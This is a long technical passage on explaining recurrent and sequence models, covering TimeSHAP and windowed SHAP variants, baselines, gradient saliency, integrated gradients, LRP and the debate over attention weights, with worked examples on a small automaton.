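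Bento and colleagues tested this on a GRU that detects account takeover, where a fraudster gets into someone else's bank account. They used about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings from Feedzai, the fraud-detection company where they worked. On 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, a tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median length from 138.5 events to 14. The paper bases its statement that such sequences can shrink to 10 per cent of their length on this result. The mean fell by a smaller proportion, from 182 to 33, and at least one sequence still had 1,130 events.

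Pruning also made the scores more stable. The median sequence has about 2¹³⁹ subsets, and TimeSHAP sampled at most 32,000 of them, so its scores vary between runs. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.71 times their mean without pruning and 0.98 times with it. Scores close to zero inflate this ratio, but it still suggests that anyone explaining a single long sequence should repeat the calculation before relying on the result, although averages over many sequences are safer.

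On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the score and earlier events for 59 per cent. A method that froze the hidden state would have attributed the whole score to the latest event, which could be misleading. In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the transaction that triggered the explanation had an attribution of only 0.001, while an event four steps earlier had one of 0.48. That event was a change to the account settings, followed by a login and a transaction, a pattern fraud analysts recognise as typical of stolen accounts.

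The client's age was among the most influential features, with an average contribution of 0.09, about the same as the type of event. Bento and colleagues then audited the network and found that it had a higher rate of false alarms for older clients. The scores gave them a reason to check for this disparity but could not have established it alone, because older people are more often victims of this kind of fraud, and a network could give weight to age without wrongly flagging more of them.

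In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least, which is false for some tasks, such as spotting an anomaly in the middle of a recording. The objection is only partly fair, because TimeSHAP scores the older steps as a group before merging any, and a single decisive early event would normally keep that score high.

Redundant evidence is a more serious problem. On the string aaacb, with baseline c, the first two a's together score 0 in the two-part test because the third a is enough without them. TimeSHAP would merge them into one player, and the full calculation would give this player 1/6, the third a 1/6 and the b 2/3. Without merging, each a scores 1/12 and the b 3/4. Pruning can therefore change the scores of events it does not merge, and a part that looks unimportant in the test can receive a sizeable score afterwards.

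### Windows, segments and shapelets

For measurements such as heart rate, even a short recording has hundreds of time points, and a single point rarely means much. Most later variants therefore score stretches of time. WindowSHAP comes in three versions. The first cuts the series into windows of equal length, and the second slides one window along the series and compares it with everything outside it. The third starts with one long window and repeatedly halves windows with high scores. On clinical series of 120 hourly steps, merging ten neighbouring steps took 80 per cent less computing time than KernelSHAP. In the third version, a window whose two halves push the output in opposite directions can score near zero and so not be split.

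Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, reduce the calculation to two players, the window and the rest of the series. If x is the series, the score of a window is

½ · [ f(x) − f(x without the window) + f(the window alone) − f(baseline) ].

This takes four outputs, two of which are the same for every window. Each window's score is then spread over its time points and averaged where windows overlap. The paper calls the result exact, which is true for each two-player game, but the scores from separate games need not add up to the whole output. With single letters as windows and baseline c, the formula gives the letters of aacb scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1/2, which leaves half the output unexplained. Occlusion also gives both a's 0. Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, applies the same formula to segments found by an algorithm that detects changes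 in the series, then splits the highest-scoring segments to find which parts matter.

Researchers disagree about whether the position of the segment boundaries makes much difference. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAPEX* that classifiers respond to characteristic short patterns, called shapelets, and that equal windows may cut a shapelet in two. Their method, ShapeX, learns a small set of shapelets from the data, finds the stretches of a series that match them, and computes Shapley values for those stretches. To save time, it considers only subsets of segments connected to the one it is scoring.

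The ShapeX paper compares its method with seven others, mainly on transformers. On four artificial datasets with a known pattern planted in each series, the test was how well the highest scores picked out the pattern. ShapeX beat the second-best method by 58 per cent on average, though much of this comes from a gain of 146 per cent on one dataset. On heart recordings with the relevant section marked, ShapeX reached 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.66 for the next best method. On 112 further datasets without such markings, the test was how well the classifier still performed after the time points with the lowest scores were altered. On average, it performed best when the scores came from ShapeX.

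The planted patterns mark where the answer is, but the network does not always use them to find it. Le Nguyen and Ifrim make this criticism of earlier studies that compared explanations of trained models with human markings. They tested their method on a hand-written rule, so they knew the correct scores. The test on the 112 datasets avoids the problem because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

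In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about boundaries after comparing eight ways of dividing a series on five datasets with four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the method of choosing them, and segments of equal length usually did as well as any others. Dividing each segment's score by its length, so that long segments did not dominate, improved the results in most cases.

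The two findings are compatible because seven of the eight methods that Papadeas and colleagues tried look for changes or repeated patterns in the series itself, while ShapeX learns patterns that help to tell the classes apart. Huang and colleagues got worse results when they replaced their learned segments with equal ones, but they tested this on only two datasets. Equal segments are a sensible default until someone tests learned ones more widely. None of the four classifiers in the comparison was a recurrent network, so the result may not apply to the models that researchers extract automata from.

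With many sensors, the players can also be groups of variables. *ShaTS* (2025) treats each of the 44 sensors and actuators in an industrial system as one player over the whole window. Its running time stayed nearly constant as the windows grew longer, whereas computing ordinary SHAP values for every reading and adding them up soon took more than a second per window, too slow for real-time use. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups by both variable and time, so each player covers several related variables during one time segment. According to the paper, earlier methods divide the data along only one axis and so miss patterns that involve several variables at once.

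### Predictions at every step, and the order of symbols

Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, adapted TimeSHAP to networks that make a prediction after every step. Their method, IT-SHAP, explains each prediction using only the steps up to that point. Because hospital stays differ in length, it also masks steps that a patient's record does not contain. On aacb with baseline c, explanations of this kind would be all zeros after each of the first three letters, because the automaton rejects a, aa and aac just as it rejects c, cc and ccc. The explanations reflect only changes in the output, so they would not show that the first a had changed the automaton's state.

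The study used records of 3,502 intensive-care patients in Madrid, 548 of whom had an infection resistant to several drugs. A GRU predicted on each of the first 14 days whether a patient would develop such an infection. According to IT-SHAP, an early culture of non-resistant *Staphylococcus* or *Pseudomonas* raised the prediction, while earlier cultures of less dangerous germs lowered it. The paper recommends isolating patients with these *Staphylococcus* or *Pseudomonas* cultures on admission. The scores only weakly support this, because they show what the network relied on, not what causes resistance. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues also trained a version of the network with attention weights, and found that these gave more detail than IT-SHAP and agreed better with clinical knowledge. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show which method represents the network's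 behavior more faithfully.

All these methods leave the symbols they keep in their original places, so the scores carry no information about order. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *REX*, describe the same problem in LIME and in Anchors, which looks for a set of words that is enough to determine the prediction. A sentiment network rated "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative, but Anchors explained both with the words "never" and "fails". Liu and Zhang delete words and swap neighbouring ones as well as replacing them, and they allow explanations to include conditions on position. The explanation for the first sentence is then that "never" comes directly before "fails".

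For an LSTM that classified sentences, this raised the share of inputs to which an explanation applied from 5.1 to 12.3 per cent, and the explanations were right slightly more often. For a network that detected anomalies in heart recordings, the share also rose, but precision fell from 99.3 to 93.5 per cent. Liu and Zhang did not apply the idea to SHAP. Doing so would require players such as "the a comes before the b", which are not parts of the input that one can simply remove.

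### Sequences that could never occur

Shapley methods run the model on many sequences that nobody has observed. The fraud study replaces each removed event with an average event, which may not resemble any real login or transaction. Replacing part of a heart recording with zeros creates a sudden jump at each end. Training does little to constrain a network's outputs on such inputs, and they can be strange, as when the email network accepted 25.net. Since a Shapley value averages over many of these outputs, it may partly reflect behaviour that real inputs never trigger.

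Zeros are a common baseline for time series because they seem neutral. Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained a standard classifier on each of 49 two-class datasets and gave it an all-zero series. On 42 of the datasets, the classifier assigned this series to one class with a probability above 0.95. They recommend a baseline for which the classifier gives each class a probability near 0.5, and suggest the average of the training series as a candidate. Papadeas and colleagues found that zeros and averages usually gave explanations of similar quality, though averages sometimes did better. Huang and colleagues instead draw a straight line between the two ends of the removed stretch, which avoids jumps at those points. On the heart recordings, replacing this line with zeros lowered their result only from 0.72 to 0.71.

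Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP would avoid impossible inputs. They define v(S) as the model's average output over real inputs that contain the symbols in S, so the missing symbols take values that normally occur with the remaining ones. This gives conditional SHAP values. To make the calculation practical, Lundberg and Lee then assume that the features are independent and fill in the missing symbols without regard to the remaining ones. Researchers call the results interventional values because the calculation sets the missing symbols directly, as an experimenter would.

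Conditional and interventional values can disagree even for the three-state automaton. Suppose that only two strings ever occur, aacb and aaaa, equally often. The automaton accepts the first and rejects the second, so the average output is 1/2. With conditional values, either the c in third place or the b in fourth place is enough to identify the string as aacb, so each scores 1/4, although the automaton ignores every c. With interventional values, the b scores 1/2 and the c scores 0, but computing these scores requires running the automaton on aaab and aaca, which never occur.

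Conditional SHAP values show what a symbol reveals about the prediction, including through other symbols that tend to occur with it. Interventional values show what the model does with the symbol itself. They suit anyone who wants to know how a network works, but they rely on its behaviour on unusual inputs. Huang and colleagues interpret their scores as interventional, meaning that they measure a segment's causal effect on the model's prediction, not on the true outcome.

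Another option is to train a model to cope with missing inputs. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues built a forecasting model that can predict from any subset of its features by blocking attention to the others. The method needs no baseline data, but it explains only models built this way. Such a model learns to forecast as well as it can from the remaining features, so its SHAP scores are probably closer to the conditional kind.

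Interventional SHAP values were the right kind for the fraud study's finding about age. Bento and colleagues replaced each client's age with the average, regardless of the other features. If the network had ignored age, the SHAP value for age would have been about zero, however closely age was linked to other signs of fraud. A high conditional SHAP value would not have shown that the network used age.

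## Gradient saliency in recurrent networks

SHAP needs only a network's outputs, so it has to run the network on many altered sequences. Someone who also has the network's weights can differentiate its output with respect to its input, using software that already computes similar derivatives for training. The simplest gradient methods need only one forward pass and one backward pass, which together give the derivative for every entry of every symbol's embedding.

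### Four ways to score a symbol

Let S be the output to explain, such as the score for "accept", and xₜ the embedding of the symbol at step t. The gradient ∂S/∂xₜ is a vector of slopes, one for each entry of the embedding. Plain saliency is the length of this vector:

‖∂S/∂xₜ‖.

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a symbol's embedding. This sensitivity can differ greatly from the symbol's contribution to the output. If a network is already almost certain of its answer, the output may be nearly flat around the input, so even the decisive symbols have slopes close to zero. Plain saliency also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish symbols that support the answer from those that oppose it.

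Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the corresponding entry of the embedding and adds up the results:

xₜ · ∂S/∂xₜ.

Gradient times input would be exactly the symbol's share of the output S if S were a weighted sum of the inputs. For any other network, it assumes that the gradient stays constant between the actual input and the zero vector.

Integrated gradients drops that assumption. The method, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

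(xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂xₜ ds.

Integrated gradients produces scores that add up to S(x) − S(x′). The line from the baseline x′ to the input x crosses the region where the output changes, so a flat stretch near the input distorts the scores less. A few dozen points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) points out that the method reduces to gradient × input with a zero baseline and a single step. The method assumes that the network's response to blended embeddings is informative, although no real word lies halfway between "bank" and zero.

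Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses no slopes. It starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit j adds zⱼₖ (its activation times the connecting weight) to the input of unit k, then j receives the same proportion of k's relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ · zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ.

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls conservation, although constant terms in the network can absorb some of it. The rule assumes that each input is responsible for a unit's output in proportion to its contribution to the unit's sum. This works badly when large contributions cancel. Contributions of 1 and −0.99 sum to 0.01, so the two inputs would receive 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation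 at Inference Time* (2026) describes the same instability. Implementations usually reduce it by adding a small constant to the denominator.

LSTMs also multiply quantities, which the proportional rule doesn't cover. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) uses an earlier solution that treats each gate as a fixed number. This rule divides the relevance of the cell state cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ between its two terms in proportion to their values and assigns none to the gates. In the two-cell LSTM described in the first section, the a's affect the second cell only through its gates, so the rule would assign them no relevance for an acceptance that depends on them.

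### Gradients on the example string

Differentiating the three-state automaton requires representing its letters as vectors, with (1, 0, 0) for a, (0, 1, 0) for b and (0, 0, 1) for c. A blend of letters then has the same blend of their matrices. The automaton's output f is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each letter's vector when the other letters are fixed.

Each slope of f is therefore the automaton's output with a given letter in a given place. The automaton accepts aacb with any letter substituted in any one of the first three places, so all nine of those slopes are 1. It accepts only b in the last place, so the slopes there for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0.

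| Method | First a | Second a | c | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 | no meaning |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient × (input − cccc) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline cccc | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| LRP, products split equally | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 15/16 |

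Plain saliency gives its lowest score to the b, the only letter the string needs. Increasing any entry of the first three vectors raises f, although replacing any of those letters with another leaves f unchanged. Gradient × input uses the slope for the letter present at each position, which is always 1, so the c scores as high as the b and the scores add up to four times the output. Multiplying the slopes by the difference between each letter's vector and the vector for c instead gives the same scores as occlusion.

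Integrated gradients with a zero baseline corrects the sum of the scores but still credits the c. At point s on the line from the baseline to the input, every letter's vector is s times its full size. The slope for one letter is the product of the other three, s³, which averages 1/4 between 0 and 1. Each letter therefore scores 1/4, as it would in any accepted string of four letters. A zero vector has a matrix of zeros, which erases the automaton's state, so replacing the c with zero does as much damage as replacing the b. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) similarly object that additive scores for text divide the effect of "not interesting" between the two words when the negative meaning comes from their combination.

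The LRP rule used for the table divides relevance equally between the two factors whenever the automaton multiplies its state by a letter's matrix. The final b gets half, the c before it gets half of the rest, and so on back to the initial vector, which gets the remaining 1/16. This halving comes entirely from the rule. A rule that treats each letter as a gate gives all the relevance to the initial vector and 0 to the four letters.

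### When integrated gradients equals SHAP

With the baseline cccc, integrated gradients gives the Shapley values that the previous section found for it. At the point s, each letter's vector is s parts that letter and 1 − s parts c. Because f is multilinear, its value there is the automaton's average output when each place independently holds its own letter with probability s and c otherwise. The first a changes the output only if the second place holds c and the last holds b, which has probability (1 − s)s and averages 1/6 over all s. The b changes the output if at least one a is in place, which has probability 2s − s² and averages 2/3.

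To see why these are Shapley values, suppose that each letter returns to the blank string at a random time between 0 and 1. At time s, every other letter has already returned with probability s. Integrated gradients measures the average effect of a letter returning at that moment, then averages over all times. Random return times put the letters in random order, so the result is the letter's average effect over all orders. In symbols, the slope for letter i at the point s is

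Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of  s^|S| (1 − s)^(n − 1 − |S|) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S is now a set of letters, as in the SHAP formula. The integral of s^|S| (1 − s)^(n − 1 − |S|) from 0 to 1 is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, the weight in that formula. The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this result in 1972.

A trained LSTM is not multilinear, because its tanh functions and gates are nonlinear. Its output on a blend of a and c need not be the average of its outputs on the two letters, and the training data contains no such blends. Even a small change to the automaton breaks the equality between integrated gradients and Shapley values. A model that squares the automaton's output gives the same answer for every string, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the Shapley values don't change. Integrated gradients, however, now gives 2/15, 2/15, 0 and 11/15, only because it also uses inputs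 that are not strings.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows the same weakness with two models that give the same output on all data that can occur. A variable with no direct effect on the outcome should score zero in both, but plain saliency, integrated gradients and two variants gave it a nonzero score in the second model. SHAP with baseline c has a milder form of this problem because its altered strings still consist of real letters.

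SHAP and integrated gradients may still agree fairly well on a real LSTM. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, compared them on a network that recognises 20 faults in a simulated chemical plant. The two methods mostly picked out the same measurements, but differed on four faults. For one of these, a disturbance in the mix of raw materials, SHAP favoured the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients favoured the temperature and valve of the reactor's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative because the variables it favoured had departed further from normal. That makes the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the network. They also averaged the scores over 100 samples per fault, so the methods may disagree more on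 single predictions.

### Why the scores of early symbols fade

In the automaton, the slope for the first a passes through the matrices of the three later letters without shrinking. In a recurrent network it usually shrinks. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient for the symbol at step t of a sequence of length T as

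∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · ( ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} ⋯ ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ.

The bracket contains one factor for each later step, so it holds 50 factors for a symbol 50 steps before the last one and none for the last symbol. In an Elman network, each factor combines the recurrent matrix Wₕ with the slope of tanh, which is never more than 1. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which the matrix shrinks vectors by at least half, so less than a thousandth of the gradient remains after ten steps. Matrices that stretch vectors can instead make the gradients for early symbols explode.

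In an LSTM, the direct route from one cell state to the next multiplies the gradient only by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 0.5 per cent of the gradient remains after 50 steps, but if it stays at 0.99, about 60 per cent remains. Ismail and colleagues derive an approximation in which every step also multiplies the gradient by the output gate and the slope of tanh. This overstates the fading, because the cell state goes to the next step without passing through the output gate or tanh. Those apply only once, when the network reads out the final cell state.

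How much an LSTM's gradients fade depends on what its gates have learned. Gates that hold information over a long gap can also let a gradient back across it, so fading isn't inevitable. But the gates learn from the same fading signal, as Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) point out in *The RNN Homunculus*. They trained networks to compare two symbols at opposite ends of a sequence. On long sequences, LSTMs and GRUs fell to about 50 per cent accuracy, the level they could reach by reading one symbol and guessing. Placing the two symbols close together near the end of a fifth of the training sequences raised average accuracy on the long ones to about 90 per cent or more.

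A small gradient for an early input can also be correct. If the forget gate has erased an early symbol, the network no longer uses it. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) relies on this when it uses gradients to find the past events behind a GRU's anomaly alerts. Gradients are misleading when an early input has a small gradient but a large effect, for example because many redundant inputs have saturated the output.

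### Experiments on vanishing saliency

Ismail and colleagues tested this in 2019 on artificial series with 100 steps and 100 variables. Each series was random noise, with 1 added to or subtracted from every value in a "box" of certain variables and steps. The LSTM had to tell whether 1 had been added or subtracted, so a good saliency map would highlight the box. They measured the overlap between the map and the box with a weighted Jaccard score, where 0 means no overlap.

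With the box in steps 30 to 70, the LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time, but its overlap score was 0.000. The network can only have used the box, so this is the experiment's clearest evidence that the saliency map missed the input behind the predictions. When the box came in the first 30 steps, the score was again 0.000, but accuracy was only 53.4 per cent. That LSTM had learned almost nothing, so its score is not evidence against the map. The same is true of three other datasets with accuracies near 50 per cent. When the box came last, the overlap score was still only 0.019. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because noise outside the box lowers them even for a perfect map.

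Brain scans from the Human Connectome Project provide better evidence that an LSTM can use inputs with low gradient saliency. The LSTM was trained to identify the task a person was doing from a recording that ended with a period of rest. The rest period contained no useful information, since networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 per cent of the LSTM's most salient values came from it. Ismail and colleagues found that removing the most salient tenth of values reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the values most salient for a modified LSTM reduced it by 6 per cent.

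At each step, the modified LSTM reads a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route to early inputs. Its overlap score on the middle box was 0.124. But using it means training a new network from scratch, so it doesn't repair the explanation of an existing LSTM.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) compared ten attribution methods on a larger benchmark of 70 artificial datasets. It tested LSTMs, the modified LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results only for networks with over 95 per cent accuracy. For plain LSTMs, masking the highest-scoring values reduced accuracy no faster than masking values in a random order. Across all the networks, the methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable within them.

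To correct this, Ismail and colleagues masked each time step, measured how much the whole saliency map changed, and did the same for each variable. They then multiplied the two results to get a new score for each value. On a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The correction takes far more computation, and it matters little for strings or text, where each step holds a single symbol.

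### What later work found

More recent results are more favorable to integrated gradients. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that earlier tests underrated it by masking all the top-scoring points at once. If some points raise the prediction and others lower it, their effects cancel, and a method that found both kinds scores poorly. Their test removes the points one at a time, highest score first, and adds up the size of each change in the output.

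Jang and colleagues applied the test to a GRU that predicted deaths in intensive care. Over the first 50 points removed, integrated gradients scored 0.342, against 0.204 for the best of the newer methods, which learn which points to mask. Their variant of integrated gradients scored 0.366. It keeps random stretches of the series at their original values while the rest shrink to zero, so the inputs along the path look more like real data. However, its scores no longer add up to the change in output. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is also biased, because alternately removing points with opposite effects makes the output swing back and forth, which inflates the total.

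In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM that estimates how many more cycles a jet engine will run before it fails. Setting the 20 per cent of sensor readings ranked most important to zero moved the estimate by 35.8 cycles with integrated gradients and 35.3 with occlusion. On two harder datasets, occlusion did clearly better, moving the estimate by 61 cycles against 42 for integrated gradients on one and 52 against 35 on the other. Without a comparison with randomly chosen readings, it is hard to tell how good these figures are.

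Adding a little noise to the readings hardly changed the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Retraining the LSTM from a different random start changed them much more, lowering the correlation to 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The explanations of both networks could still be faithful, since two networks can use different sensors to solve the same task. But an engineer who wants to know which part of the engine is wearing out should be cautious about either explanation.

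Saliency scores can also concentrate on recent inputs in models other than LSTMs. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) applied integrated gradients to language models and found that scores usually peaked at both the earliest and latest words. In Mamba-1.4B, a newer model with a recurrent design, they peaked mainly at the latest words. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, found that gradient and SHAP maps for two intensive-care patients highlighted the current time step and left earlier ones almost empty. Their model was a transformer, which can access earlier steps directly, so a long product of derivatives is an unlikely cause. The patients were already in circulatory failure at the chosen moments, so the latest readings may have mattered most.

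### Subject-verb agreement

Hao used LRP to study how an LSTM language model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "The keys on the table". The model might match the verb to its subject, or it might rely on an accidental pattern in its training text. Hao traced the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms back to the words, then counted how often the subject received the largest relevance score, positive or negative.

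Across ten sentence types, the more often the subject had the highest saliency, the more often the model chose the right verb form, with a correlation of 0.65. In sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", the subject had the highest saliency only 16 per cent of the time, and the model was right 69 per cent of the time. Hao concludes that the model couldn't handle this construction but generally identified the subject in the other types.

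The second conclusion is less secure. In six of the ten types, the subject scored highest in fewer than half the sentences. Sometimes this made sense, as in "The farmers smile and swim", where the first verb already shows that the second should be plural. The model was right on 99 per cent of such sentences, although the subject scored highest in only 25 per cent. But "the" often scored as high as the nouns, even though it is the same in singular and plural. The LSTM may use "the" to adjust the weight of the noun that follows, as Hao suggests, or LRP may be giving credit to the wrong word. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the trained model makes its choice.

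## Attention weights as explanations

Gradients and SHAP require extra computation after the network has made its prediction, whereas an attention layer computes a weight for every input position while the network is making it. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they can be read as each position's share of the credit for the prediction. Researchers often display them as a heatmap over the text and treat the darkest words as the reasons for the answer. In 2019 several groups tested whether this interpretation is justified and disagreed about the results.

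### Attention over hidden states

Without attention, an LSTM's classifier sees only the final hidden state. With attention, it sees a weighted average of all the hidden states h₁ to h_T. A small network first gives each state a score,

eₜ = v · tanh(Whₜ + b),

where training sets v, W and b. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the weights determine the average, known as the context vector:

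αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)  and  c = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

The classifier computes its answer from c. If the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the scores for the passage also depend on a vector that summarises the question.

The weight αₜ applies to the hidden state at position t, which reflects more than the symbol at t. In an ordinary LSTM, that state summarises everything up to that point. Many of the networks in the 2019 dispute were bidirectional. They join the states of a forward LSTM and a backward LSTM at each position, so every joined state can contain information from the whole text.

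The two-cell LSTM from the first section shows the effect when it reads the string aacb. Its first cell registers an a, and its second a later b. Suppose the classifier accepts if the second entry of the context vector is above 0.5.

| | First a | Second a | c | b | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | |
| One weighting | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | (1, 0.7) |
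| Another weighting | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | (1, 0.7) |

Both weightings give the same context vector and therefore the same output, but the first would highlight the first a and the second the c, which the LSTM ignores. The 0.70 is also misleading, since the state at the b is (1, 1) only because an a came earlier. In cccb it would be (0, 0). If the attention layer put nearly all its weight on the last position, the heatmap would show almost no weight on the two a's, even though the LSTM rejects the string without them.

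### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on ten datasets, for tasks that included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about a passage. They reasoned that attention weights, if they show importance, should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance do. Kendall's τ between attention and gradients averaged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Kendall's τ between attention and the effect of removing single words averaged from 0.05 to 0.44.

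These correlations are hard to interpret on their own, because gradients are not the correct answer either and a long text contains many words with tiny scores whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge both problems, but point out that gradients and word removal agreed better with each other than with attention on almost every dataset, despite the same noise. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This result is more informative, because it suggests that attention weights become misleading when the hidden states combine information from different words.

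Jain and Wallace then looked for other weights that would give the same prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one scathing film review, the network predicted a 0.01 probability of a positive review, with a high weight on "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

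They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. To measure how far two weightings differ, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weightings and about 0.69 for weightings that don't overlap. Many alternatives came close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classed as showing diabetes. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the output.

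In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the classifier. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The main network design applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

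Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the label stayed the same for more than 84 per cent of documents in every dataset. This is partly because documents are redundant, and several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sports. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, highest weight first, until the label changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight. In every network that mixed information across words or sentences before the attention layer, the number of documents whose label changed sooner with the gradient order was at least 1.6 times the number whose label changed sooner with the attention order.

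The comparison somewhat favours gradients because here they measure the effect on the predicted label, while a heavily weighted state might matter because it supports a different label. But the results again depended on mixing. Labels changed after fewer removals in networks whose states drew on only two neighbours on each side, and after even fewer in networks with no mixing. In the networks without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

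### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They objected that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so it could not have produced weights that somebody sets by hand for one text. They argued that a convincing alternative would have to come from a trained network whose weights differ from the original network's on every text. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one.

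They first checked whether the networks needed attention by setting all the weights equal. On two sets of news articles, F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped these datasets as uninformative. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) raises a similar objection to the earlier studies. It found that fixing the weights had little effect on text classification, and warns that conclusions from that task may not apply to translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

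Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second LSTM, the adversary, to match the first one's outputs while using attention weights as different from the first one's as possible. On film reviews, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902. With the same training settings, the F1 of the adversary for the diabetes notes fell to 0.690. An LSTM can thus learn very different weights for some tasks, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found them less extreme than those from the search on single texts.

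They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
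| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned, and on three of the four tasks far better than the adversary's. Ordinary attention weights are therefore not arbitrary. But the test shows only that they highlight words useful for the task, and the LSTM that produced them may have relied on other words.

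Requiring a trained adversary also changes the question, because the adversary is a different network. Two networks can use different input words to reach the same answers, so the adversary's weights can't show that the first network's heatmap is wrong. Jain and Wallace's alternatives at least concern the network whose prediction needs explaining. In the aacb example, we can see without training a second LSTM that moving weight from the first a to the c makes no difference to the original.

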